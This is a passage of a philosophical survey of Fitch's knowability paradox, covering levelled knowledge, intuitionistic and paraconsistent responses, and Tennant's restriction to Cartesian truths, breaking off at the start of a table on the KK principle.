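Paseau holds that the level of a piece of knowledge depends on how someone came to know it as well as on what is known. In *The Knowability Argument and the Syntactic Type-Theoretic Approach*, Rosenblatt (2014) quotes his example of the winning penalty in the 2008 Champions League final. Suppose you know₁ that either Giggs or Ronaldo scored it. If I learn that you know this, and that Ronaldo missed, I can infer that it was Giggs. I then know₂ that Giggs scored, because my knowledge depends on a fact about yours.

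Massimiliano Carrara and Davide Fassio object that the only reason to divide knowledge into levels is to escape the paradox. Raclavský (2018) replies in *The typing approach to Church-Fitch's knowability paradox and its revenge form* that the levels follow from Bertrand Russell's vicious circle principle, under which a proposition about all propositions of some kind can't itself be of that kind. Levels also remove the contradiction in Socrates' knowing that he knows nothing, since he can know₂ that he knows₁ nothing. Giaretta (2009) derives a separate paradox about propositions, similar to one of Russell's, in *The Paradox of Knowability from a Russellian Perspective* and concludes from it that knowledge needs levels.

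These are good reasons to have levels, but levels alone don't block the proof. The proof fails only if K₂p doesn't imply K₁p, and Raclavský concedes that the rules about levels don't settle this. He argues that knowing₂ requires a reason of a higher level, which knowing₁ doesn't provide. He may be right, but the person who works out that Giggs scored knows it in the ordinary sense of "know". If the knowability principle was about that sense, dividing knowledge into levels replaces it with a different principle.

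Carrara and Fassio also argue that K₂p shouldn't be allowed when p is an ordinary proposition. The typed proof would then use K₁p instead, and the contradiction would return. This objection is weaker. Raclavský answers that the levels are cumulative, so whatever applies to propositions of a higher level also applies to those of lower levels.

Jago tries to restore the contradiction by claiming that people know₁ that p if and only if they know₂ that it is true that p. He then runs the proof on "It is true that p, and nobody knows₁ that p". Raclavský replies that "it is true that p" is equivalent to p, so Jago's claim makes knowing₁ that p equivalent to knowing₂ that p, which the typed theory denies.

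Bjerring reports Hart's complaint that the typed theory still implies that each truth is known by somebody at some level. Williamson had raised the same difficulty. Consider "p, and nobody knows that p at any level". If somebody knew this at some level, she would also know p at that level, and the second half would be false, so nobody can know it. Raclavský objects to the phrase "at any level" because the number in K₁ is part of the symbol and can't be replaced by a variable. We could introduce a new relation between propositions and level numbers, but it would need levels of its own, and then the contradiction would disappear again.

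This reply is consistent, but the typed theory can't express some statements we understand. One example is that nobody knows, by perception, by inference from what others know, or in any other way, how many hairs Caesar had when he died. So the theory doesn't show that someone could know such a truth.

Volker Halbach found another problem for versions in which "knows" and "necessary" apply to sentences. Take the sentence "Necessarily, nobody ever knows this sentence". If it is true, nobody could know it, which contradicts the knowability principle. So it is false, and since people know only truths, nobody knows it. We have just proved that nobody knows it, so this is necessary, and the sentence is true after all. Rosenblatt explains that levels for knowledge alone don't stop this argument. He considers adding levels for necessity, or weakening the knowability principle, and finds both unattractive.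 According to Raclavský (2017), Paseau blames a rule of modal logic in Halbach's argument, not the levels.

### A truth that implies every other truth

What counts as a proposition also matters. Intensionalism, a popular view, holds that propositions true in exactly the same possible situations are the same proposition. Goodsell and colleagues argue that this view fits badly with distribution. Suppose a child knows that there are 28 children in her class. In every possible situation where this is true, the number of children is also perfect, meaning it equals the sum of its smaller divisors. According to intensionalism, "there are 28 children" is therefore the same proposition as "there are 28 children and their number is perfect". The child knows the first, so she knows the second, and by distribution she knows that the number is perfect, even if she has never heard of perfect numbers.

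There is a more extreme case, a proposition they call α:

α: everything that is actually true is true.

Here "actually" always refers to our own situation, even when we are considering a different one. In our situation α is trivially true. But if Caesar had had one more hair, something that is actually true, such as that he had an even number of hairs, would have been false, so α would have been false too. α is true only in situations that agree with ours about everything, so it necessitates every truth. Yet α seems easy to know, because it can be proved with a little logic.

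For any truth p, intensionalism implies that α is the same proposition as "α and p". So if we know α, we know "α and p", and by distribution we know p. Anyone who has followed the last paragraph would then know every truth, even without the knowability principle. This also defeats Williamson's argument, which needed a truth that isn't part of any known conjunction, because every truth p would be part of the known conjunction "α and p".

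A critic might deny that we know α and say we know only that the sentence expressing it is true. A supporter of the knowability principle can't easily say this, because her principle implies that somebody in some possible situation knows α. Since α must be true in that situation, the situation is the same as ours in every respect, including who knows what. So somebody in our situation knows α.

Many philosophers would respond by giving up intensionalism and treating propositions as structured, somewhat like sentences. Goodsell and colleagues don't want to rely on that response, so they look for arguments against the knowability principle that assume neither distribution nor any view about intensionalism.

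Their first argument involves a neglected printer called Patty, which prints two sentences before someone destroys it:

- 2 + 2 = 5.
- Nobody ever knows anything on Patty's list.

Patty's list contains just the propositions that Patty actually prints, and it stays the same when we consider other situations. The second proposition is that nobody knows anything on the list. It is true, because nobody knows the first proposition, which is false, and nobody knows the second, since nobody gives Patty any thought. But if anybody knew the second proposition, it would have to be true, and then nobody would know it, because it is on the list. So the second proposition is a truth that nobody could know.

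A verificationist can deny that Patty's second sentence expresses the proposition it appears to express, and there is independent reason to think this can happen. Suppose Patty had printed only "Everything on Patty's list is false". If that were the only proposition on the list, it would be true if and only if it was false. So everyone has to admit that printed sentences don't always express exactly what they seem to.

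Goodsell and colleagues reply that the problem doesn't depend on printers. If a collection of propositions includes the proposition that nobody ever knows any member of that collection, the verificationist has to hope that somebody knows at least one member. Sometimes somebody does. For example, an unplugged printer called Billy is printing nothing, so the propositions that Billy isn't printing include the proposition that nobody ever knows any of them, but they also include the proposition that grass is green, which people know. However, there is no obvious reason why every such collection should contain something that somebody knows. Goodsell and colleagues claim only that this argument should trouble verificationists.

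They regard their other argument as decisive. Let D be the proposition that nobody ever knows anything and that the mass of the sun is exactly x kilograms, where x is a particular number. D is false, since people know things. They then consider "α or D".

| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "α or D" is true. | α is true. |
| 2 | In some possible situation, somebody knows "α or D". | The knowability principle |
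| 3 | D is false in that situation. | Somebody there knows something. |
| 4 | α is true in that situation. | Factivity makes "α or D" true there, and D is false. |
| 5 | That situation agrees with ours about who knows what. | α necessitates every truth. |
| 6 | Somebody in our situation knows "α or D". | From 2 and 5 |

The argument works for every value of x. Different values give different propositions, even for an intensionalist, because a universe without life could have contained a sun of any of these masses. So the knowability principle implies that for every number x, somebody at some time knows the corresponding proposition. We can come to know the proposition for any particular number we choose by proving α and adding "or D". But there are infinitely many numbers, most of them are extremely long, and nobody will ever think about most of these propositions.

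This argument doesn't depend on distribution, so appealing to fools doesn't help the verificationist avoid it. Goodsell and colleagues also give an intuitionistic version. A verificationist could deny that the proposition α exists, but Goodsell and colleagues point out that step 5 needs only a weaker proposition, one that is true and entails, for each proposition that nobody knows, that nobody knows it.

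### Leaving out the Fitch conjunction

Fan accepts distribution and factivity but objects to applying the knowability principle to the Fitch conjunction. "Every truth" in the principle covers only graspable propositions, those that can be stable candidates for knowledge. If a proposition is graspable, so are its negation and the proposition that somebody knows it. But the conjunction of two graspable propositions need not be graspable.

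We can show with a model that the knowability principle, read in this way, doesn't imply omniscience. The model has three situations, the first of which is ours, and we can again describe them in terms of Caesar's hairs.

| | Even, nobody counts | Even, a servant counts | Odd, a servant counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number is even | true | true | false |
| The number is odd | false | false | true |
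| Somebody knows it is even | false | true | false |
| Nobody knows it is even | true | false | true |
| It is even, and nobody knows it | true | false | false |

The model counts only the first four rows as graspable propositions, which excludes the Fitch conjunction in the last row. Two of the four are true in our situation: that the number is even, and that nobody knows it is even. Nobody in our situation knows either one. But somebody knows the first in the middle situation, and somebody knows the second in the right-hand situation, where the servant has found that the number is odd. So every graspable truth is knowable, though some are unknown.

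The model is fine as logic, but whether the restriction is principled depends on why the Fitch conjunction isn't graspable. Fan says that some conjunctions are too much for a finite mind. This is a sensible reason for leaving out very long ones, and he uses it against Humberstone's argument about Ann and Bob. But the Fitch conjunction is short, and anyone who has followed the proof understands it. For this case he gives a different reason, that the conjunction defeats itself as a candidate for knowledge. His evidence is that knowing it would lead to a contradiction, which the first part of the Church–Fitch proof shows. He denies that this is circular, but it is hard to see what "not graspable" adds here to "provably unknowable".

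He does try to separate the two ideas with the example of a past event that left no trace, which he says is graspable but not knowable because nobody could gather the evidence. But a truth about such an event would refute even his restricted principle. He could reply that somebody might have observed the event at the time, as a servant might have counted Caesar's hairs, but that would make the event knowable, so it would no longer illustrate the difference.

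The rule about negation causes a more serious problem. Suppose the servant counts the hairs and finds that the number is even. He can then know the negation of the Fitch conjunction "the number is even and nobody ever knows it". Fan holds that people can know only graspable propositions, so this negation must be graspable. By his own rule, the negation of a graspable proposition is graspable too, and in his framework negating a proposition twice gives back the same proposition. Fan must therefore count the Fitch conjunction as graspable, give up the rule about negation, or exclude a proposition that the servant plainly knows.

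The restriction could also block the argument about the sun's mass, because Fan doesn't require graspable propositions to have graspable disjunctions. But "α or D" doesn't defeat itself, since anyone who can prove α can know the disjunction, and it isn't always too long to grasp. Fan would need another reason to exclude it, one that applies to propositions people can understand and, in some cases, already know.

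## Rejecting classical logic

Many anti-realists reject classical logic for reasons that have nothing to do with Fitch's proof. Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, which is that for every p, either p or not-p. If a statement can be true only when someone could know it, and we have no way of finding out whether p, we seem to have no grounds for assuming that either p or not-p is true. Intuitionistic logic, which grew out of constructive mathematics, drops this assumption, and Fitch's proof fails in it. A more radical reply is to accept that some contradictions are true.

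### What "not" and "there is" mean to an intuitionist

In classical logic, the meaning of a logical word depends on when sentences containing it are true. Intuitionists instead explain the word by what it takes to prove those sentences. Sander (2006), in *Fitch's Paradox and the Problem of Shared Content*, relies on the intuitionist explanation.

| Statement | What an intuitionist needs in order to assert it |
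|---|---|
| p or q | a proof of p or a proof of q |
| if p then q | a method for turning any proof of p into a proof of q |
| not p | a method for turning any proof of p into a contradiction |
| there is something that is F | a particular thing, and a proof that it is F |

A method that is sure to produce a proof is as good as having the proof. Outside mathematics, "proof" has to mean something like conclusive evidence.

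Suppose a detective shows that the butler and the cook can't both be innocent, because nobody else had a key. Classical logic lets her conclude that the butler is guilty or the cook is. An intuitionist would first want evidence against one of them in particular, or a sure way of getting it. For the same reason, an intuitionist who has shown that not everything has some property can't always conclude that something lacks it.

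Intuitionists also reject the step from "not not p" to p. To assert "not not p", we need only show that nobody could refute p, and this may give us no way to prove p. Intuitionists still accept reductio when it shows that p leads to a contradiction and concludes not-p, because that is what "not" means. But if not-p leads to a contradiction, they conclude only "not not p".

### Where the proof stops

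Intuitionists can accept the proof up to line 9, the claim that the Fitch conjunction is not true. The first part uses reductio only to reach a negation, that nobody knows the conjunction. The problem is the move to line 10, "if p is true, somebody at some time knows it", which combines several steps into one.

| Step | Formula | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ¬(p ∧ ¬Kp) | It is not the case that p is true and nobody ever knows it. | Line 9 of the proof |
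| b | p | p is true. | Assumption |
| c | ¬Kp | Nobody ever knows that p. | Assumption, for reductio |
| d | ¬¬Kp | It is not the case that nobody ever knows that p. | b and c together contradict a |
| e | p → ¬¬Kp | If p is true, it is not the case that nobody ever knows it. | From b–d |
| f | p → Kp | If p is true, somebody at some time knows it. | Classical logic only |

The intuitionist stops at step e. She has to accept that no truth is unknown, but not that every truth is known.

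This still sounds wrong, because surely some truths are unknown. In *Intuitionism disproved?* (1982), Williamson argued that anti-realism survives, though he wasn't hoping it was true. Intuitionists can express our ignorance by denying that all truths are known, ¬∀p (p → Kp). In classical logic this implies that there is an unknown truth, but in intuitionistic logic it doesn't, just as the detective's evidence didn't show which suspect was guilty. Intuitionists only have to avoid giving examples of truths that nobody will ever know. Williamson asks, in a remark that Florio and Murzi quote, "why should they attempt something so foolish?" In *Knowability and constructivism* (1988), he concluded that the proof gives anti-realists a reason to revise their logic.

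It may seem impossible that no truth is unknown and yet not all truths are known. But imagine an inquiry into an endless list of truths, which establishes the first truth at stage one, the second at stage two, and so on. At every stage some truths are still waiting, and this will never change, so at no stage can the inquirers say that all the truths are known. They also can't say of any particular truth that it will stay unknown, because they will get to it. In intuitionistic logic, "not" works like this: we can assert "not A" at a stage only if A will not hold then or at any later stage. (A stage is a state of information, not a date, so at stage one nobody can yet assert that someone at some time knows the second truth.)

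However, the list has to be infinite. If "not not A" and "not not B" both hold, then so does "not not (A and B)", and the same goes for any finite number of statements. So an intuitionist who accepts the knowability principle can't consistently deny that all the truths on a finite list are known. Suppose a list includes, for every Roman senator, the statements that he had an even number of hairs when he died and that he had an odd number. Most of us would say that people don't know all the truths on this list. The intuitionist can't say this, although she doesn't have to say that people do know them all.

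### Caesar's hairs again

In 2001 Michael Dummett tried limiting the knowability principle to basic statements. By 2009, Bjerring reports, he thought the weaker conclusion, p → ¬¬Kp, was the best statement of anti-realism. He read it as the claim that if p is true, there is "an obstacle in principle" to our denying that anyone will ever know p.

Dummett also had an answer to examples like Caesar's hairs. Nobody can give a specific example of a truth that nobody ever knows, because they would have to know that it was true. In a passage quoted by Florio and Murzi, Dummett says the realist can instead offer "a pair of statements one of which is true". In our example, these are the Fitch conjunctions for "even" and "odd". But to know that one of them is true, we have to know that the number was even or odd. Dummett held that we can't assume this about something that people could once have found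 out but no longer can.

He only refused to assert that the number was either even or odd. He was not suggesting that it was neither, which would be a contradiction even in intuitionistic logic.

Dummett allowed that any natural number, however large, is either prime or composite, because we have a method that would in principle decide the question. Caesar's servant had a method too, since he could have counted Caesar's hairs. So on the Ides of March the servant could have said that the number of hairs was even or odd, but it seems that on Dummett's view nobody could say so after the cremation. Yet the number was supposed to be no threat to the knowability principle because someone could have counted the hairs at the time. If a past opportunity is enough to make a truth knowable, it is unclear why it isn't enough to let us say that the number was even or odd.

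### Percival's argument

Philip Percival's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, assumes only that nobody ever knows whether the number was even or odd. It doesn't assume that the number was one or the other. Let p be the proposition that the number was even.

| Line | Formula | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p | Nobody ever knows that the number was even, and nobody ever knows that it wasn't. | Assumption |
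| 2 | ¬Kp → ¬p | If nobody ever knows that it was even, it wasn't even. | From the knowability principle |
| 3 | ¬K¬p → ¬¬p | If nobody ever knows that it wasn't even, it is not the case that it wasn't even. | The same, with ¬p in place of p |
| 4 | ¬p | The number wasn't even. | From 1 and 2 |
| 5 | ¬¬p | It is not the case that the number wasn't even. | From 1 and 3 |
| 6 | ¬(¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p) | Line 1 is false. | 4 and 5 contradict each other |

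Line 2 follows from step a of the earlier table. If nobody ever knows that p, then p can't be true, because otherwise it would be a truth that nobody ever knows. Every step is valid in intuitionistic logic, so an intuitionist who accepts the knowability principle has to deny that there is any question to which nobody ever knows the answer.

The anti-realist can use Williamson's move again and say that not every question gets an answer, ¬∀p (Kp ∨ K¬p), without saying that some question goes unanswered. As before, though, she can't say this about a finite list of questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Kvanvig objects to such restatements in general. He asks why we should prefer them to the common-sense claims they replace, and how the anti-realist would explain why those claims seem so obvious.

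Line 2 is strange even without the rest of the argument. Tennant (2002), in *Victor vanquished*, notes that the unrestricted knowability principle implies in intuitionistic logic that whatever nobody ever knows is false, and in classical logic that every truth is known. The first result isn't obviously much better than the second, since a servant's failure to count Caesar's hairs shouldn't make it false that the number was even.

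David DeVidi and Graham Solomon reply that consequences like this one are central to any theory that explains truth in terms of knowledge. Their reply is plausible in mathematics, where "nobody ever knows that p" would mean that we can turn any supposed proof of p into a contradiction, and then p is false. For Caesar's hairs, we have only good evidence that nobody counted them. An intuitionist might therefore say that we are never justified in asserting line 1 about them.

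Dummett himself conceded too much for this defence to work. Florio and Murzi quote his remark that the chance of new evidence is sometimes so remote that we are entitled to say that people will never know whether p. If "never" contains the intuitionist's "not", Percival's argument shows that this claim about p is a contradiction. If it contains a weaker, everyday "not", we can use that "not" to form a new Fitch conjunction and ask whether anyone could know it.

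### Accepting that every truth is known

Some intuitionists think that even p → Kp is harmless. An intuitionist's "if p then q" requires a method for turning a proof of p into a proof of q, and Sander argues that such a method is easy to find here. Someone who reads a proof of p will know that p, and can then notice that they know it. So "if p, then somebody at some time knows that p" means only that people know what they have proved, and a realist can agree with that. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* likewise treats the paradox as a pseudo-problem that arises from reading intuitionistic principles classically.

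W. D. Hart noticed the same argument in 1979 but thought it counted against intuitionism, because we have good inductive grounds for believing there are truths nobody knows yet. Sander replies that Hart starts with the intuitionist's "if" but reads the conclusion with the classical "if".

Sander is probably right about Hart, but his defence makes the knowability principle trivial too. If p → Kp is true just because of what "if" means, so is the weaker p → ◊Kp. Sander accepts this, and concludes that realists and anti-realists who use the same formulas are not speaking the same language. The proof then no longer threatens the anti-realist, but the formula no longer expresses the claim she and the realist were arguing about, which was that no truth is unknowable. It would be surprising if that claim followed from the meaning of "if".

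### Rocks that nobody thinks of

*Unknowable Truths* also gives an intuitionistic version of its second argument, about the mass of the sun. The classical version showed that if the knowability principle is true, then for every number x, somebody knows "α or D", where α necessitates every truth and D says that the sun has a mass of x kilograms in a universe without knowledge. An intuitionist who accepts the principle must accept a conclusion almost as strong. As in the classical argument, she can show that somebody knows "α or D" in a possible situation where α is true. If nobody in our situation ever knew "α or D", α would necessitate that nobody ever knew it, so nobody in the other situation could know it either. It is therefore not the case that nobody ever knows "α or D".

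The intuitionist must accept that, for every number x, it is not the case that nobody ever knows the corresponding proposition, because only the further step to "somebody knows it" requires classical logic. Goodsell and colleagues find this conclusion deeply implausible, because for some values of x surely nobody will ever consider the proposition.

Dummett's reading of "not" seems to help. He suggested that "not A" means that we could not, even in principle, be in a position to assert A. The intuitionist is then claiming that, for each number x, we could never be in a position to assert that nobody knows the proposition about x. This is quite plausible, because as soon as we choose a number, we can prove α and add "or D", and then somebody knows the proposition.

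Goodsell and colleagues reply that Dummett's reading of "not" is at fault because it makes an obviously false sentence plausible. Their example is the claim that there is no rock that nobody ever thinks of. This is false, since there are rocks deep underground and on distant planets that no one will ever have reason to think of. But it is plausible on Dummett's reading, because we could never be in a position to assert, of a particular rock, that nobody ever thinks of it. We would have to think of the rock to do so.

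Dummett's "not" is also too strong in other cases. You may not be jumping right now, but you could have decided to jump and told us, so we could have been in a position to assert that you were jumping. On Dummett's reading, it would therefore be wrong to say that you are not jumping.

Goodsell and colleagues don't conclude that intuitionists must accept classical logic, since an intuitionist can reject Dummett's reading. She could also answer the argument about the sun in Williamson's way, by saying that people don't know the proposition for *every* x, without admitting that there is an x for which nobody knows it. This is consistent because there are infinitely many numbers. But this answer isn't available for a finite list, such as the list of masses smaller than the sun's actual mass, written with a hundred decimal places, even though that list is far too long for people ever to get through.

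### Accepting a contradiction

In classical and intuitionistic logic, a theory that contains a contradiction implies every statement, but in a paraconsistent logic it need not. Dialetheists go further and hold that some contradictions are true. JC Beall and Graham Priest have used these ideas to defend the knowability principle, following a suggestion by Richard Routley.

Their evidence that knowledge can be contradictory is the knower paradox, which Santos (2017), in *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability and the Knower Paradox*, credits to David Kaplan and Richard Montague. Let k be this sentence:

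k: Nobody ever knows that k is true.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose somebody knows that k is true.
2. Only truths can be known, so k is true. So nobody ever knows that k is true.
3. If instead nobody knows that k is true, then nobody knows it. Either way, nobody knows that k is true.
4. This is just what k states, so steps 1–3 prove k.
5. Whoever has followed the proof knows that k is true.
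6. So somebody knows that k is true, and nobody ever knows that k is true.

Most philosophers think the argument behind the knower paradox goes wrong somewhere, perhaps in the principle that a proof gives us knowledge. Dialetheists accept its contradictory conclusion. In *Fitch's Proof, Verificationism and the Knower Paradox*, Beall argued that until someone solves the knower paradox, it gives some evidence that knowledge is inconsistent, and Fitch's proof should not persuade verificationists to abandon their view.

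Dialetheists reject the reductio at line 4 of the Church–Fitch proof. For them, the contradiction at line 3 is not enough to show that nobody knows the Fitch conjunction. If p is an unknown truth, the knowability principle still implies that it is *possible* for somebody to know p while nobody ever knows p. Dialetheists reply that the sentence k shows that such things actually happen.

Santos thinks this approach to the knower paradox is defensible but does not carry over to Fitch's proof. The knower paradox involves one strange sentence that refers to itself, whereas the knowability principle requires a possible contradiction for *every* unknown truth. If Caesar had an even number of hairs and nobody ever knows it, there has to be a possible situation in which somebody knows that the number was even and nobody ever knows it. An ordinary fact about hair gives us no reason to think such a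 situation is possible. Beall had raised the same objection to his own proposal.

Priest tried to find less exotic cases. In one, the only knowers are God, who knows everything, and Gabriel, who can ask God anything but never asks how far Évora is from Lisbon. Let d be the actual distance, and let m be the proposition that the distance is d and Gabriel never knows this. Priest argues that Gabriel could ask whether m is true. If God says yes, Gabriel learns the distance, and m is false. If God says no, we can kill Gabriel before he learns the distance, and then m is true. Priest concludes that the question leads to a paradox, not that Gabriel couldn't know m.

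Santos replies that in any situation where m is true, Gabriel never learns the distance, so God never tells him that m is true. Since God answers every question, Gabriel never asks. He does ask in other possible situations, but m is not true in them. So the story contains no situation in which Gabriel knows m.

In Priest's logic, the contradiction also can't be confined to some other possible situation. Beall points out in *Knowability and Possible Epistemic Oddities* that this logic retains the principle that no contradiction is possible. So if a contradiction about Caesar's hairs is possible, then in the actual situation it is both possible and not possible.

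Beall describes three ways to avoid this. The first adds a single possible situation in which every statement is true. Every truth is then knowable, because somebody knows it in that situation. But somebody there also knows every falsehood, and Beall rejects this option because anyone, including a classical logician, could accept the knowability principle on those terms.

Beall's second option has no contradictions, but adds abnormal situations in which people can know a conjunction without knowing its parts. Carrie Jenkins asked whether what people have in those situations is really knowledge, and Beall says he doesn't know how to settle this.

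The third option allows contradictions in other possible situations but not in ours, by letting some statements be neither true nor false. As Greg Restall objected, its simplest form makes every truth possibly both true and false. Beall suggests requiring this only for Fitch conjunctions, but leaves open whether the knowability principle would still hold. He finds the principle plausible but knows of no good arguments for it, which makes even the least drastic of these changes hard to justify.

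## Limiting which truths must be knowable

An anti-realist who does not want to revise logic can admit that the knowability principle has exceptions. The first part of the proof shows that nobody could know a Fitch conjunction, so she might exempt these conjunctions from the principle. But she then has to decide which other truths to exempt, and she needs a better reason for her choice than that it blocks the proof.

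### How much to exempt

Tennant exempts very little. He calls a statement Cartesian if we can assume without contradiction that somebody knows it, and he claims only that Cartesian truths are knowable:

p → ◊Kp, provided that Kp is consistent

"Caesar had an even number of hairs" is Cartesian, but adding "and nobody ever knows it" produces a conjunction that is not, because a contradiction follows if somebody knows the whole conjunction. The principle therefore doesn't apply to the Fitch conjunction, which blocks the Church–Fitch proof at line 8. Percival's intuitionistic argument fails too, because it depends on the same step.

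In 2001 Michael Dummett made a much larger exception, requiring only basic statements, meaning grammatically simple ones, to be knowable. The truth of complex statements depends on their parts in the usual way. If p is basic and true, somebody could know that p, and the Fitch conjunction adds that nobody ever does. Dummett called this "precisely the type of situation" his anti-realist wanted to allow for.

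Tennant objects that this gives up the anti-realist's main argument against classical logic, which is that we have no right to assume that either p or not-p is true when there may be no way of finding out which. Stephenson's *How to Solve the Knowability Paradox with Transcendental Epistemology* repeats two of Dummett's examples of such statements: that nobody will ever build a city on a particular spot, and that Jones, who never faced danger, would have been brave if he had.

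Neither of these is basic. In arithmetic, the basic statements are ones like "7 + 5 = 12", which we can settle by calculating. A mathematician who uses classical logic can therefore accept Dummett's restricted principle without changing anything. Tennant adds that Dummett gives no reason for exempting so many complex truths that people plainly could know.

Restall (2005), in *Not Every Truth Can Be Known*, applies a weaker requirement to every truth: it must be equivalent to a conjunction of individually knowable truths. The Fitch conjunction about Caesar meets this requirement because a servant could have known the first half and a historian can know the second.

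Restall points out that his thesis is trivial if people could have known things that are actually false. We can see why by taking any truth p, however well hidden, and a coin that could have landed either way in full view. Now consider two statements:

- p, or the coin landed heads.
- p, or the coin didn't land heads.

Both are true because p is true. Somebody could have known the first by seeing the coin land heads, and the second by seeing it land tails. Together they are equivalent to p, so p passes Restall's test even if nobody could ever find out anything about it.

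To avoid this, Restall can count a statement as knowable only if it is actually true. But then, as Bjerring reports, he has to give up the rule that whatever is possibly possible is possible. Suppose Caesar had an even number of hairs but could have had an odd number. If he had, somebody could have known it, so it is possibly possible for somebody to know that the number was odd. By the rule, somebody could know that it was odd, and since only truths now count as knowable, it was odd. The same reasoning would show that everything that could have happened did happen. The rule is standard when "possible" covers every way things could have gone, so Restall needs a narrower kind of possibility.

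Kelp and Pritchard require only that somebody could justifiably believe each truth. According to Bjerring, they think this serves the main purpose of the knowability principle, which was to rule out truths that lie beyond all evidence. Some Fitch conjunctions can meet this requirement. For example, someone could justifiably believe "Caesar didn't have exactly 91,304 hairs, and nobody ever knows that he didn't" on probability alone if, as many philosophers think, high probability can justify a belief without giving knowledge.

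The statement "p, and nobody ever justifiably believes that p" is a harder case. Anyone who justifiably believed it would justifiably believe p, which would make the whole statement false. Even if such a mistaken belief can be justified, as Kelp and Pritchard have to say, a truth that people could justifiably believe only when it is false is hardly accessible to them.

### Whether the exceptions are ad hoc

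In 1999 Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig complained that Tennant had given no reason for his exception apart from the paradox. A realist can explain why some truths are unknowable, because she thinks truth does not depend on knowledge. Hand and Kvanvig wanted Tennant to explain the exception using the anti-realist's own conception of truth.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tennant replied that philosophers often restrict their claims in similar ways, and that his restricted principle is the one worth arguing about. Fitch's proof shows at most that logic makes some truths unknowable. Realists usually believe something more interesting, that some truths are unknowable because of what they are about. For example, there may be events in a region of the universe from which no signal could ever reach an observer. Tennant's principle denies that there are unknowable truths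 of this second kind, so Fitch conjunctions are not counterexamples to it.

This also helps with a related complaint. Nunley's *A Critique of Cartesian Knowability* reports that Tennant's opponents, especially Williamson, think the restriction makes anti-realism trivial. But Tennant claims that a truth can be known whenever logic doesn't prevent it. That is bold and may well be false, whereas it would be trivial to claim that all knowable truths can be known.

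However, a bold claim can still have an arbitrary exception. Douven (2005), in *A Principled Solution to Fitch's Paradox*, observes that any important principle that leads to paradox may be just as important after we add "except where this leads to paradox". He also thinks Hand and Kvanvig ask too much, since a good reason for the exception could come from the nature of knowledge or belief rather than the nature of truth.

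Tennant had offered one reason of this kind. In a lifeless universe it would be true that nobody ever thinks anything, and nobody could know this, because knowing it would involve thinking. So if the knowability principle is supposed to be necessary, it needs exceptions whether or not Fitch was right. Douven answers that this justifies exempting only the truths that nobody could think, and people can think a Fitch conjunction.

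Douven's own reason is that knowledge requires justified belief, and nobody could justifiably believe a Fitch conjunction. He compares it to "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining", which may be true although the speaker can't consistently believe it. He bases a restriction on this idea and argues that, given two assumptions about knowledge and belief, his restriction is equivalent to Tennant's. But the statement about 91,304 hairs looks like a Fitch conjunction that someone could justifiably believe. Douven has to say that odds alone never justify a belief, while Kelp and Pritchard need only say that they sometimes do.

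Hand himself later suggested a more promising reason. He distinguishes a procedure for verifying a statement from carrying it out, and argues that a procedure can exist even if nobody could perform it. Consider the statement "This match works, and nobody ever strikes it". We know how to check each half, by striking the match or by locking it away until it rots, but the first check makes the second half false. Likewise, checking that Caesar had an even number of hairs makes it false that nobody ever knows this. This explains how we can understand a Fitch conjunction that nobody could verify, without suggesting that any truth is hidden from us. However, it doesn't show that Tennant's restriction exempts the right truths, because others might also become false when somebody checks them.

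### Pottery and books

Williamson (2000), in *Tennant on knowable truth*, argued that a more complicated version of the proof defeats the restricted principle too. Let p be the statement that there is a fragment of Roman pottery at a certain spot. Let n be the number of books actually on Williamson's desk. If there are 13 books, n is 13, even when we consider situations in which he owns more books. Now take two statements:

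- There is a fragment at that spot, and if anybody ever knows that there is, n is even.
- There is a fragment at that spot, and if anybody ever knows that there is, n is odd.

"If" has its weak logical sense here, in which "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the fragment is there and nobody ever knows that it is, both statements are true.

| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
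| 1 | The fragment is there, and nobody ever knows it. | Assumption |
| 2 | The fragment is there, and if anybody ever knows it, n is even. | From 1 |
| 3 | Somebody could know the statement at line 2. | Tennant's principle |
| 4 | In some possible situation, somebody knows that the fragment is there, and n is even. | From 3, by distribution and factivity |
| 5 | n is even. | A number that is even in one possible situation is even in all of them. |
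| 6 | n is odd. | The same argument, with "odd" in place of "even" |
| 7 | Line 1 is false. | 5 and 6 contradict each other. |

So if the fragment is there, it is not the case that nobody ever knows it. The argument would work for any pottery fragment and for most other things people might fail to discover.

Tennant replied that one of the two statements isn't Cartesian. Suppose there are 13 books. Then if someone knew the first statement, it would follow that 13 is even, which contradicts arithmetic, so the principle doesn't apply to that statement. If there are 14 books, the second statement isn't Cartesian, for the same reason. In a later reply, *Williamson's Woes* (2010), Tennant adds that the contradiction follows as soon as we apply to n the theorem that every natural number is provably odd or provably even.

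The reply works if we replace the letter n with the number itself before testing for contradictions. Oddly, nobody can then tell which of the two statements is Cartesian without counting the books. Tennant can accept this, since his principle doesn't require us to recognize in advance which truths it covers.

A version by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, which Stephenson sets out, leaves arithmetic out of it. Suppose someone has flipped a coin, and take these statements:

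- There is a fragment at that spot, and if anybody ever knows that there is, somebody knows that the coin landed heads.
- There is a fragment at that spot, and if anybody ever knows that there is, somebody knows that the coin didn't land heads.

If the fragment is there and nobody ever knows it, both statements are again true. People could consistently know either one, so both are Cartesian. By Tennant's principle, somebody could know the first. Anyone who did would know that the fragment was there, so somebody would know that the coin landed heads. Somebody could therefore know that the coin landed heads and, by the same reasoning about the second statement, somebody could know that it didn't.

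This is harmless if "could" covers everything that might have happened, since the coin might have landed either way. But anti-realists usually want a stricter sense, in which people can know only what is already so. Stephenson quotes Tennant, who explains that the possibility is for us "as knowers situated in the current state of information". In this sense, if somebody could know that the coin landed heads, it did land heads. But we can also show that it didn't, so we get a contradiction.

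Goodsell and colleagues' argument about the sun's mass also applies to Tennant's principle. The statements it uses have the form "α or D", where α is the claim that everything actually true is true. They are all Cartesian, since we can come to know any one of them by proving α. So Tennant's principle still implies that people know infinitely many propositions, most of which nobody will ever think about.

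### Knowing that one knows

Brogaard and Salerno also give a derivation that applies the knowability principle only to very simple statements. It assumes the KK principle, that whoever knows p knows that they know it. It also uses the strict sense of "could", so that only truths are knowable.

| Line | Formula | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
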